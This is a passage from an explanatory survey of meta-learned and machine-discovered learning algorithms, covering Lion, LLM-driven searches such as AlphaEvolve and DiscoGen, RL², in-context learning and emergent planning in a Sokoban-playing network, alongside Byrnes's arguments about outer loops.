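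Optimizers had used the sign of the slope for decades. Lion was new in how it mixes the current slope with a long memory of past slopes before taking the sign. This mixing mattered, because versions with only one constant did worse than AdamW when training vision transformers. The search produced a new and useful rule, but it started from a human design and kept much of its structure.

In the original tests, Lion raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 77.4%. The gain shrank to 0.7 points with heavily altered training images, and for an older type of image network it was only 0.1 points. Language models with up to 7.5 billion parameters reached the same loss with Lion as with a hand-designed optimizer. Chen and colleagues expect no advantage from Lion when each training step uses fewer than 64 examples. They acknowledge that their search space favoured methods similar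 to existing ones and lacked the functions needed to build optimizers like Shampoo.

Later assessments of Lion have been mixed. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) describes it as equal or superior to the Adam family on several large tasks. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) mentions its use in Google's advertising system, but warns that the sign function's abrupt jump from −1 to 1 can prevent some models from converging. To address this, a variant called RLion replaces the sign with a smoother function. Both papers summarise other people's results, so they can't establish whether Lion's early advantage holds up. Careful re-tests of other optimizers often found smaller gains than the original papers had claimed, which is a reason for caution about Lion's.

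Some newer searches use language models in place of random mutation, but the older approach continues. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that also arrived at updates based on signs, combined with Adam's rescaling of each slope. The paper presents this as independent support for Lion's approach, but the support is limited because the researchers knew about Lion and may have had it in mind when they chose what the search could combine. The evolved optimizer also has a shorter memory than Adam, which may suit only the short, 500-step training runs used to score it.

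## Experiments with language models proposing algorithms

A language model can replace random mutation in a search over programs. Its suggestions are more likely to make sense than random mutations because its training text includes many machine learning papers and programs.

### The propose-and-score loop

In this kind of outer loop, the language model gets the source code of an existing algorithm and its scores, and writes a new version. A computer runs the new version on some tasks and scores it, and the score goes into a later prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, so what the search learns carries over only through the stored programs and prompts.

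In their 2024 work on DiscoPOP, Chris Lu and colleagues used a language model to find loss functions for training language models on people's preferences between answers. The search starts from a hand-designed algorithm, and the model receives the scores of its earlier proposals before it writes the next one. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs and is more likely to pick high-scoring ones to modify.

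Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that searches that use language models to propose algorithms usually test tens of them. By comparison, a single run of the search that found Lion tested up to 30,000. The counting bound still limits how much information the scores can supply. Keeping the best of 30 independent proposals uses less than five bits from the scores, and even 30 yes-or-no answers, if fully used, supply only 30 bits. Specifying a program of a dozen lines takes far more. The rest of the information comes from the model's weights, which hold much of what people have published about learning algorithms. So people supply much of the design indirectly, through the literature, in addition to building the scaffold and writing the prompt.

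Byrnes argues that programmers whose learning algorithms take a long time to train would do ordinary engineering instead of running an outer loop. A language model that proposes algorithms in the outer loop automates a version of that engineering, so it might make progress with a few dozen long runs. But it makes up for the little information those runs provide by drawing on earlier human designs, which fits Byrnes's view that the main ideas come from people.

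### A head-to-head comparison

Goldie, Wang and colleagues compared language-model proposals with other ways of finding reinforcement learning algorithms. They tried to replace four components:

- LPO (Learned Policy Optimisation) replaces the penalty that stops PPO from changing a policy too much at once.
- A simple learned optimizer takes eight inputs for each weight, namely its value, its slope and six running averages of the slope.
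- OPEN, a more elaborate learned optimizer, takes 20 inputs, including how far training has progressed and whether neurons have stopped responding. The researchers tested it with and without a recurrent network.
- LPG is the rule from the grid-world experiments described earlier, which chooses for itself what agents should predict.

The researchers first used black-box search, mostly with evolution strategies. The exceptions were LPG, which used meta-gradients, and the recurrent OPEN, for which they took an existing optimizer. They then distilled the resulting networks into new ones, either of the same size or with layers half as wide, by training the new networks to give the same outputs on artificial inputs. They also distilled some of the networks into formulas. Finally, they had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, propose code in a loop based on DiscoPOP. They left out random mutation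 of programs because each candidate would have needed its own reinforcement learning runs.

For most components, meta-training used either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or four simplified Atari games. The tests covered ten environments, including other robots and a survival game, with 16 training runs in each. Because meta-learning takes a lot of compute, each method was meta-trained only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

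On LPO, o3-mini did significantly worse than the other methods in the meta-training environments but best in new ones. Its proposals stayed close to PPO, the algorithm it started from. One of them shows how close. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability once r reaches 1.2. The proposal for the Atari-like games uses the penalty

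max(0, A × [x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2)]), where x = log(r)/0.2

Raising r improves the rest of the objective at a constant rate A, and the slope of this penalty exceeds that rate above about r = 1.19. So the formula stops the increase at nearly the same point as PPO, but more smoothly. It applies no penalty to actions that turned out worse than expected, whereas PPO also limits how far their probability can fall.

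For the simple optimizer, o3-mini was by far the best method in both old and new environments, partly because black-box search failed to learn anything useful on Ant. But the comparison favours o3-mini, because its optimizers used a learning rate that the researchers had tuned separately for each environment, including the test environments. The tuned learning rates ranged from 0.00025 to 1.17.

OPEN's 20 inputs were too many for o3-mini when it started from plain gradient descent. Many of its proposals crashed, although the prompt explained the inputs and gave their ranges. Its best proposal for Ant divides each update by a measure of neuron dormancy plus 0.0000001, so the update grows ten-million-fold whenever that measure is zero. Distillation into a formula also failed, and the formula for Ant ignores the current gradient and moves every weight by nearly the same amount in the same direction,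 plus some noise.

With the recurrent version of OPEN, o3-mini started its search from Adam and did better in new environments than the black-box optimizer, which had overfitted. However, its best proposal was very similar to Adam and appeared early. Later proposals that used more of the inputs did much worse.

Goldie and colleagues couldn't use o3-mini for LPG, the component that left the outer loop the most freedom. LPG's predictions have no fixed meaning, so there was no suitable hand-designed algorithm in the literature to start from.

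Distilling a network into another of the same size sometimes improved generalization slightly, and it required no new experience for training. It worked badly for the recurrent OPEN, which has to run for up to tens of thousands of steps, while distillation used sequences of at most 100. Goldie and colleagues summarise the costs as follows:

| Method | Experience needed | Meta-training | Speed of the finished rule | Copes with many inputs or long runs |
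|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box search | High | Slow | Slow | Best |
| Distillation, same size | No extra | Slow | Slow | Good |
| Distillation, smaller | No extra | Medium | Medium | Good |
| Distillation into a formula | No extra | Medium to slow | Fast | Bad |
| Proposals by o3-mini | Low | Fast | Fast | Medium |

They recommend language models for components with a few easily understood inputs, when there is a good algorithm to start from and people can tune its settings for each new environment. For rules with many inputs, they consider black-box search practically the only option. Newer models may handle 20 inputs better than o3-mini did, but they would still have no starting point for a component with no known precedent.

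### Failure rates on generated tasks

A language model may already have seen a test problem or its solution during training (contamination). *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a program that reduces this risk by generating new discovery tasks. In one example, an agent built on a language model has to write a loss function and a network architecture for reinforcement learning, and can run experiments on Ant and the game Freeway. DiscoGen creates the test code only after the agent has finished, then tests the agent's code on two environments that the agent never saw.

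DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks by combining editable parts, datasets and settings. The tasks are less varied than that total would suggest, because one of DiscoGen's 14 domains, reinforcement learning with several agents, accounts for 98% of them, and many differ only in their datasets. The median domain has about 60,000 tasks.

DiscoBench is a small, fixed set of these tasks for comparing agents. Some tasks leave one part of the algorithm open, such as the optimizer, and others leave all the parts open at once. Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight models with three attempts per task. The table shows how often the agents produced valid code, along with chess-style Elo ratings for how well the algorithms performed:

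| | Valid, one part open | Valid, all parts open | Rating on known data | Rating on hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard human-written code | – | – | 1,129 | 1,144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 1,031 | 998 |
| Devstral2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 892 | 931 |

Across all tasks, 34% to 48% of attempts failed, many because of syntax errors or because the code worked only with the data sizes in the known datasets. The agents could have matched the human-written code on every task by reproducing it, since it fits the same interface. Yet no agent consistently beat the human-written code, even when the researchers repeated the single-part tasks until each agent had three valid solutions.

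Testing only on known data would have overstated how well two of the three models did against the human-written code. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 98 points behind that code on known data and 146 points behind on hidden data. A 146-point gap means losing about 70% of comparisons. Devstral2 also fell further behind on hidden data, while GPT-OSS 120B caught up slightly.

In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 started either from empty functions or from working human-written code. Starting from working code raised the share of valid solutions from 75.4% to 92.4%, but the results often stayed close to the original code. The good starting point that o3-mini needed may therefore also keep a search close to human designs.

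Goldie and colleagues also had a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrite the agent's instructions 30 times, guided by how the agent's algorithms performed on hidden data. When the rewriting drew on 30 tasks instead of one, the agent's rating on hidden data rose from 965 to 1,067 on new tasks from the same domains. On domains left out of the process, it rose from 983 to 1,024, a difference small enough to be noise.

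All three agents used models from 2025 with a limited number of actions, so these failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest models available by late 2026. They do show that a model trained on the literature can still fail to write working code. Testing on hidden datasets can't establish whether an algorithm is original, because an agent that remembered an obscure but excellent loss function would do well on DiscoBench without inventing anything.

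### AlphaEvolve and regret minimization

To judge whether a proposed algorithm is original, we must compare it with its predecessors. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) make this unusually easy in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, because they published AlphaEvolve's code and tested its parts separately.

They worked on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a family of methods for learning games with hidden information, such as poker. At each decision, the program computes every action's regret, meaning how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It adds up the regrets over many iterations and plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. Totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0. CFR's final answer is an average of its strategies over the iterations. Researchers measure its quality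 by exploitability, which is how much players could gain on average by switching to their best reply.

AlphaEvolve used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and started from CFR+, a well-known human-designed variant of counterfactual regret minimization. It could rewrite how the program adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. It scored candidates by their exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games.

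The result, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games and was among the top three on the others, compared with seven human-designed methods. Fourteen of those games had played no part in the search, though most were larger or smaller versions of the training games or close relatives of them. VAD-CFR makes five main changes:

- It forgets negative regrets quickly. At iteration 100, with its default settings, it keeps 99.9% of an old positive total but only 39% of a negative one, so an action that once did badly can soon return.
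- It counts the latest regrets a second time when choosing the next strategy, on the assumption that the next ones will be similar. It also raises the totals to the power 1.5, which turns a 75–25 split into 84–16.
- It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average.
- It multiplies new positive regrets by 1.1.
- It tracks how much regrets fluctuate (their volatility) and adjusts several settings accordingly.

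Li and colleagues removed these changes one at a time. Converted from their logarithmic scores, the typical effects on exploitability were:

| Change removed | Training games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out early iterations | 180,000 times higher | 100 times higher |
| Faster forgetting of negative regrets | 16,000 times higher | 12 times higher |
| Prediction and the power 1.5 | 11 million times higher | 8 times higher |
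| Boost of 1.1 | 9 times higher | 1.6 times higher |
| Volatility tracking | 7 times higher | 1.07 times higher |

Volatility tracking, the source of the V in VAD-CFR, therefore helped a lot on the four training games and hardly at all on the others. The search had overfitted part of the algorithm to the training games.

The three changes that matter most all have close human precedents. Discounted CFR, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2019, discounts negative regrets faster than positive ones. Its recommended settings use the same exponent as VAD-CFR for positive regrets and halve each negative total every iteration. Predictive CFR+ uses a prediction of the next regrets. Oskari Tammelin's original description of CFR+ in 2014 included an optional delay before averaging, which leaves early iterations out of the average. AlphaEvolve set this delay to a much more extreme value,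 half of the run. That value may be tied to the 1,000-iteration test, because a run that stops before iteration 500 has nothing in its average.

So the search mainly combined known ideas and pushed their settings further than people had. The combination was still useful, because it beat strong methods on most of the games. Li and colleagues then simplified VAD-CFR by hand into WOP-CFR, which keeps only the three important changes. On held-out games, WOP-CFR's exploitability was typically 24% lower than VAD-CFR's. As with Lion, people improved the result by deciding which parts to discard.

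A second search had a similar outcome. It worked on a method that builds up a population of strategies and decides how to mix them. Removing one of the evolved mixing mechanisms slightly improved results on held-out games, and a version that people simplified did better than the original.

Li and colleagues report only one AlphaEvolve run for each search, so their results don't show how often a search would find an equally good algorithm. All the games had fewer than 350,000 decision situations, which made them small enough to measure exploitability exactly. The researchers describe language-model search as most useful for proposing combinations that people then test and simplify.

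### Barring familiar mechanisms

Another way to look for originality is to forbid known methods. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) searched for complete reinforcement learning rules but barred actor-critic methods, temporal-difference learning and bootstrapping. They fixed the agent's network and its optimizer, Adam, and let the language model write the rest of the learning rule in Python.

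For each new candidate, the model either rewrote one major part of an existing rule or combined two rules. The search favoured pairs of parent rules that scored well but had different code. The prompt included training measurements and any error messages. Each candidate then trained agents in five environments, with five runs in each.

Each search ran for ten generations, with 24 new candidates per generation in each of its separate populations. That makes at least 240 candidates and 6,000 training runs. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, so a full search used about 1,200 GPU-hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best rules from two searches with GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 and 0.69. Two searches with Claude 4.5 Opus reached only 0.37 to 0.47, and Sygkounas and colleagues didn't analyse those rules further. The choice of language model therefore had a large effect, although each model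 was used in only two searches.

They compared the two GPT-5.2 rules, CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP, with four human-designed methods. All of the applicable methods got perfect scores on two easy balancing tasks. On the other eight, the average best scores were (higher is better):

| Environment | Used in the search? | Best human-designed method | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 (PPO) | −106 | −109 |
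| LunarLander | Yes | 250 (DQN) | 241 | 261 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −62 (DQN) | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 (soft actor-critic) | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 (PPO) | 248 | 220 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 (soft actor-critic) | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Reacher | No | −2.1 (soft actor-critic) | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 (PPO and soft actor-critic) | −27.2 | −39.9 |

At least one evolved rule had the highest average in three of these environments, and human-designed methods led in five. The result on Swimmer is impressive because the search never used that environment. But the scores come from the best point in each training run, and the evolved rules often got worse afterwards. Sygkounas and colleagues also tuned the evolved rules' settings after the search, using ranges that a language model suggested.

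CG-FPD, the winning rule, learns a model that predicts what will happen after each action. It uses the model to simulate several short sequences of actions, scores them and generates more sequences like the best ones. This refinement step is the cross-entropy method, a standard planning technique. CG-FPD then trains the agent to copy a weighted average of the sequences' first actions. The prompt had barred cross-entropy methods and imitation learning to make the proposed rule original. CG-FPD broke the first instruction and arguably the second, since it trains the agent to copy a planner.

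The rule did avoid value functions. When Sygkounas and colleagues added one to CG-FPD's planner, its best scores fell in all three environments they report (from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, for example), though results varied less between runs. The other parts of the rule had evolved without a value function and may have been poorly suited to one, so this doesn't show that value functions are a bad idea in general.

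Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are new combinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new forms of update. The bans in the prompt work somewhat like the list of expected mechanisms in the test for the highest grade of contribution, but the bans were incomplete. When the prompt banned one well-known family of methods, the search moved to another, training agents with learned models of the world, which researchers had been doing for decades. A stricter test would use a language model whose training text predates the first publication of a mechanism, and check whether the search still finds that mechanism.

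## Learning algorithms that form inside trained networks

In most of the experiments so far, people designed a place for a learning rule, and the outer loop filled it with a formula, a program or a small network. A learning algorithm can also form without such a place. If a network with some kind of memory trains on many different tasks, it may start to improve at each new task while its weights stay fixed. It then stores what it learns in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. Training produces this learning rule, and language models acquired one without anyone having to train them specifically for it.

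### RL²

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used an ordinary, slow reinforcement learning algorithm to train a recurrent network to act as a fast one, hence the title *RL²*.

For each trial, the program draws a new environment at random and lets the agent play several episodes in it. At every step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network's internal activity carries over between episodes, but the program resets it before each new environment. The slow method adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the trial. Exploring early can increase later rewards, so this objective encourages exploration without an explicit rule for it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that RL² still has an inner and an outer stage of learning, although it is a single network.

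One test used rows of slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out 1. The agent had to find the good machines without wasting too many pulls on the bad ones. The human-designed Gittins index is optimal for a closely related version of this problem. The average winnings were:

| Machines | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
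| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did about as well as the Gittins index on short trials, but on the largest problem it achieved only 88% of the index's gain over random choice. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same type of network to copy the index's choices, and it then matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent the better algorithm, but the outer loop hadn't found it. Universality proofs don't rule out this kind of failure, because they cover only what a network can represent.

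The pattern was similar in random environments with ten states and five actions. After ten episodes of ten steps, RL² had earned a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best human-designed method. After 100 episodes, RL² trailed by 1,913.7 to 1,973.9. Ten episodes allow an average of only two tries per combination of state and action, too few to learn the environment well. Duan and colleagues think RL² did better on short trials because it stopped exploring sooner.

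### The best possible learner

Suppose an outer loop trains a network to predict coin flips, with a new coin for every sequence. If the coins' chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best prediction after h heads in n flips is

chance of heads = (h + 1)/(n + 2)

After 7 heads in 8 flips, the rule gives 0.8. A network can follow this rule with fixed weights because its activity only has to track two counts.

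If half the coins had two heads and the other half had two tails, the best prediction after a single head would be 1. The same network and training method would then produce a different learning rule. The people who choose the tasks therefore determine much of the learning rule, even though they don't write it.

Both rules are Bayesian, meaning that they start from how common each kind of coin is and then take the evidence into account. Jeon and colleagues prove that no predictor can do better on average. In simplified notation, for any predictor P,

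expected loss of P = expected loss of the Bayesian predictor + D(Bayesian prediction ‖ P)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on reinforcement learning. D is never negative, so every departure from the Bayesian prediction makes the loss worse. In the first example, predicting 0.5 when the right answer is 0.8 costs an extra 0.28 bits per flip.

The proof identifies the optimal solution but doesn't show that training reaches it. In *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-Optimal Agents* (2020), Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs on prediction and slot-machine problems simple enough to have a known optimal solution. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal learner. Mikulik and colleagues also trained models to translate between the internal states of the two, and found a close correspondence. The LSTMs had apparently learned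 to track much the same statistics as the optimal learner, like the two counts in the coin example. These are strong results for small problems, but in each case the outer loop arrived at a solution that people already had.

### Does GPT-3's few-shot learning count?

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The trained model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its input. If the input lists several words with their translations and ends with an untranslated word, GPT-3 will usually translate it. This is in-context learning, often called few-shot learning when there are only a few examples.

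Jeon and colleagues describe this kind of training as meta-learning in which each document is a separate task. A network can better predict the later words of a document if it has picked up the topic, names and style from the earlier ones. Training to predict text therefore rewards learning within a document, even if that isn't its purpose.

Byrnes's argument about slow outer loops is weak here because these inner loops are very short. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens in sequences of at most 2,048, which makes roughly 146 million inner loops, with an error signal at every token.

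Commenters under *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* raised GPT-3 as a counterexample to Byrnes's statement that people had invented every known learning algorithm. Byrnes had said that a learning algorithm should be able to do things like read a book and then understand its subject better. One commenter pointed out that GPT-3 can read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it. The commenter suspected that Byrnes was really defining a learning algorithm as one that humans understand, which would make it unsurprising that humans had designed them all. Another commenter expected abilities like few-shot learning to become black boxes, but not the algorithms that train networks.

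In an update to the essay, Byrnes partly conceded the point, accepting that the trained GPT-3 is in a sense a learning algorithm and that an automated search developed it. But he thinks it's the wrong type of learning algorithm to be an AGI by itself. Being an AGI by itself is a separate criterion, "Inner As AGI", which requires the algorithm found by the search to work without further help from the outer algorithm. He illustrates this with a person who, when asked a hard question, doesn't offer to have descendants who might be able to answer it. So the dispute shifted from who had designed GPT-3's in-context learning to how far such learning can go.

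One limit is the finite context, though this isn't Byrnes's main reason. He asked how much information activations can hold, which can be roughly calculated. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token carries at most 15.6 bits, and a full context carries at most about 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. The network computes its activations from those tokens and its weights, so the activations can't contain more new information than that. Some newer models accept a million tokens, which raises the limit to about 2 megabytes, but this is still tiny compared with GPT-3's 175 billion weights.

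Byrnes mainly objects that activations can't support an ever-growing body of knowledge. He thinks someone who has never seen a banana hat can understand one immediately by combining familiar ideas, without any change to the brain's synapses. Learning linear algebra does require such changes, in his view, because it involves too many new concepts that build on each other. He compares GPT-3's in-context learning to understanding the banana hat, and its training to learning linear algebra. He also doubts that working memory, a notebook or a recurrent network's state could replace well-organised long-term knowledge. A bicycle mechanic learns thousands of connected facts and recalls the right one when a chain feels loose, whereas a long list of notes gets harder to use as it grows.

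The commenter who had raised few-shot learning doubted that humans, except perhaps mathematicians, meet this standard, especially without paper. An AI system could write what it learns to an external memory, or a recurrent network could have a hidden state large enough to do the job of synapses. The commenter wouldn't be surprised if continuing to change the weights were more efficient, but would be surprised if the difference were many orders of magnitude.

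A third commenter agreed with Byrnes that AGI would need to change its weights after its initial training. The commenter found it strange that a system might store English in its weights and French, learned later, in some completely different form. But the commenter expected a meta-learned rule to make the later changes, in which case Byrnes could be wrong about who will design that rule, even if he is right that the weights must change.

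Byrnes also asked what happens when GPT-3 reads something that contradicts what its weights contain, and whether activations can act as if they overwrite weights. Benoit Dherin and colleagues showed in *Learning without Training* (2025) that in one sense they can. In a transformer, the attention step gathers information from the context and passes a vector on to a layer with weights W. Suppose the vector is a without the context and b with it. Then

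Wb = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(b − a)aᵀ/|a|²

Adding the context therefore has the same effect on this layer as changing its weights by ΔW. But ΔW differs from token to token because it depends on a. It also disappears when the context is removed, so it doesn't provide the lasting knowledge that Byrnes wants.

Byrnes's remaining objection is that builders would have to solve the same problem twice. Their own algorithm would have to build an open-ended understanding of the world in the network's weights. The trained network would then have to do the same in its activations, using a different algorithm that nobody understands. He expects that builders whose own algorithm had succeeded would keep running it rather than wait for the network to develop another.

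He adds that it would be hard to train for the second, because the more a system already knows, the less it gains from learning. For example, a system that already knows biology could pass a quiz on a biology textbook without learning from the book. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is small, and RL² avoids it because its environments are random, so the agent can't know the answers beforehand. But random slot machines require almost no knowledge of the world, and it's much harder to invent millions of unfamiliar textbooks. Byrnes says his case against such systems is probably the weakest part of his argument about how an AGI could come to understand the world.

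GPT-3 is good evidence that an outer loop can produce a useful learning algorithm that people didn't design. Its training also solved the problem twice on a small scale, without anyone planning it. GPT-3 isn't evidence that the same approach works for learning over months, where inner loops are long and Byrnes's argument about scarce feedback applies again.

### Gradient descent in the activations

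Researchers have also tried to find out what rule a transformer follows when it learns in context. The best-known answer is gradient descent, and the simplest case takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, with y = wx for some unknown w. A learner that starts with w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error gets w = α(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …). For a new input x*, it therefore predicts

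y* = α[y₁(x₁x*) + y₂(x₂x*) + …]

A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input to measure how similar they are, multiplies each earlier answer by that similarity, adds up the results and scales the sum by α. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), α = 0.2 and x* = 3, this gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is the right answer. The outer loop has to find weights that make the layer do this calculation with a suitable α.

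In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on many random problems of this type, with several input numbers instead of one. After training, a one-layer network's predictions closely matched those from one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate. Deeper networks matched several steps of an improved version that also transforms the inputs between steps.

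This result may not extend to language models, because these transformers were trained only on regression problems, not on text, and the exact match requires a simpler form of attention than language models use. A single layer of that kind can also implement few other algorithms. Theorists have since proved that, for random problems of this sort, its best possible weights implement a version of one gradient step. The match may therefore be due as much to the architecture, which people chose, as to the search.

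In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a real language model. A gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers can change with the order of the examples in its input. Shen and colleagues also found other differences in behaviour. Transformers can do gradient descent in their activations, and small ones learn to, but nobody has shown that this explains few-shot learning in large language models.

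### General learning or a list of known tasks

A network can appear to learn in context when it only recognises tasks from its training. Suppose the outer loop uses two regression problems, y = x and y = 3x. A network can solve both by checking which one fits the first example. Given the pair (1, 2), it would still choose a slope of 1 or 3, whereas a general learner would find the slope of 2.

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Louis Kirsch and colleagues studied when each kind of solution appears. They turned a set of labelled images into many tasks by scrambling the images with random matrices and shuffling the labels. Ten labels alone can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. The transformers memorised their tasks, failed to learn from their inputs at all, or learned a general method that also worked on new tasks, depending on the number of tasks,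 the size of the model and the details of training. The changes between these outcomes were often abrupt. Performance depended more on how much memory the network could use for its next prediction than on its number of weights, which fits Byrnes's concern about how much activations can hold.

*Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023) found a similar threshold. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like an ideal Bayesian learner that considers only those tasks, so they failed on new ones. With enough training tasks, they behaved like a standard regression method that works for any task. They then matched the Bayesian ideal for their training tasks less closely, but were much better at learning new tasks.

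General learning can also disappear during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that some networks first learn to use the examples in their input and later switch to answers stored in their weights, while their training loss keeps falling. Either strategy could solve the training tasks in these experiments. The result supports Byrnes's worry about incentives, since training puts less pressure on a network to learn from its input once its weights contain the answers. This switch can't happen as easily if the tasks keep changing, as in RL².

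### Planning in Sokoban

Byrnes doubted that training could get a plain LSTM to do something equivalent to tree search, except very slowly. The closest test so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a recurrent network called DRC that plays Sokoban very well. They trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning and didn't give it a model of the game or a planning procedure.

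DRC's weights stay fixed while it plays, and it doesn't learn new rules, so any planning it does isn't a learning algorithm. But Byrnes used tree search as his example of a mechanism that a black box might contain without its builders knowing. If training can produce planning, it might produce other complex mechanisms too.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside DRC. In the version they trained, each layer's memory has 32 numbers for every square of the board. They used one set of linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from those numbers which way a box would next leave the square, if at all, and another set to predict from which side the player would next enter it. Both depend on what the agent does later in the game. The probes did far better when given the network's memory than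 when given the board itself, so the network must have already worked out much of the plan.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short route. Then they added the probes' own patterns to the memory, marking the short route as unused and pointing the agent towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, compared with random patterns of similar size:

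| Layer changed | Player's route, probe patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels for each kind of route came from rotating and reflecting only 25 designs. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Forcing a box in a particular direction worked 49% of the time, but at least one alternative direction worked in 82.5% of cases. The agent often resisted changes that would have trapped the box.

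Plans also improve with time. When Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for five steps, the plans they read from its memory became more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. The accuracy of its plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step while it was circling, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other games. Making the agent wait six steps at the start eliminated about three-quarters of the early circling. The agent had evidently learned to gain time for computation before making an irreversible move.

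It's less clear that the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, estimating how good each is and picking the best. They found no estimate of a plan's value in the network. The levels where extra time helped also weren't the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine many positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC doesn't search in this sense. Bush and colleagues think it does evaluate plans, but their evidence is a set of examples in which it drops a blocked or longer route.

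A later study explains much of how the plans form. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels of the memory stand for directions of movement. If the channel for "right" is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. It activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
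2. Its convolutional filters extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can form.
4. Where paths conflict, the more strongly active one suppresses the other.

Erasing the stored values in the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also used their explanation to modify the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards. After they multiplied the path-extending filters by 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level. They found similar structures in four other trained networks.

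These results count against the broad version of Byrnes's doubt, because training produced a planning method that nobody had programmed. The network extends many paths at once, using the small, local filters it already has, rather than simulating games one after another and keeping track of its place, as tree search does. This suggests that an outer loop may find a different method that suits the network, a possibility Byrnes's example leaves out, instead of a slow imitation of the familiar one.

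DRC is also more specialised than the plain LSTM he had in mind. Its designers gave it a memory laid out like the board, filters that connect neighbouring squares, and three rounds of computation before every move, all of which suit a game in which boxes move one square at a time. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in other networks and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say that nobody knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Guez and colleagues were also looking for planning when they built DRC, so the outer loop didn't find a principle its designers hadn't expected, which the strict test for the highest grade of contribution requires. The way the network plans was less predictable, and nobody could describe it in this much detail until about six years later.

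## What researchers find when they take learned rules apart

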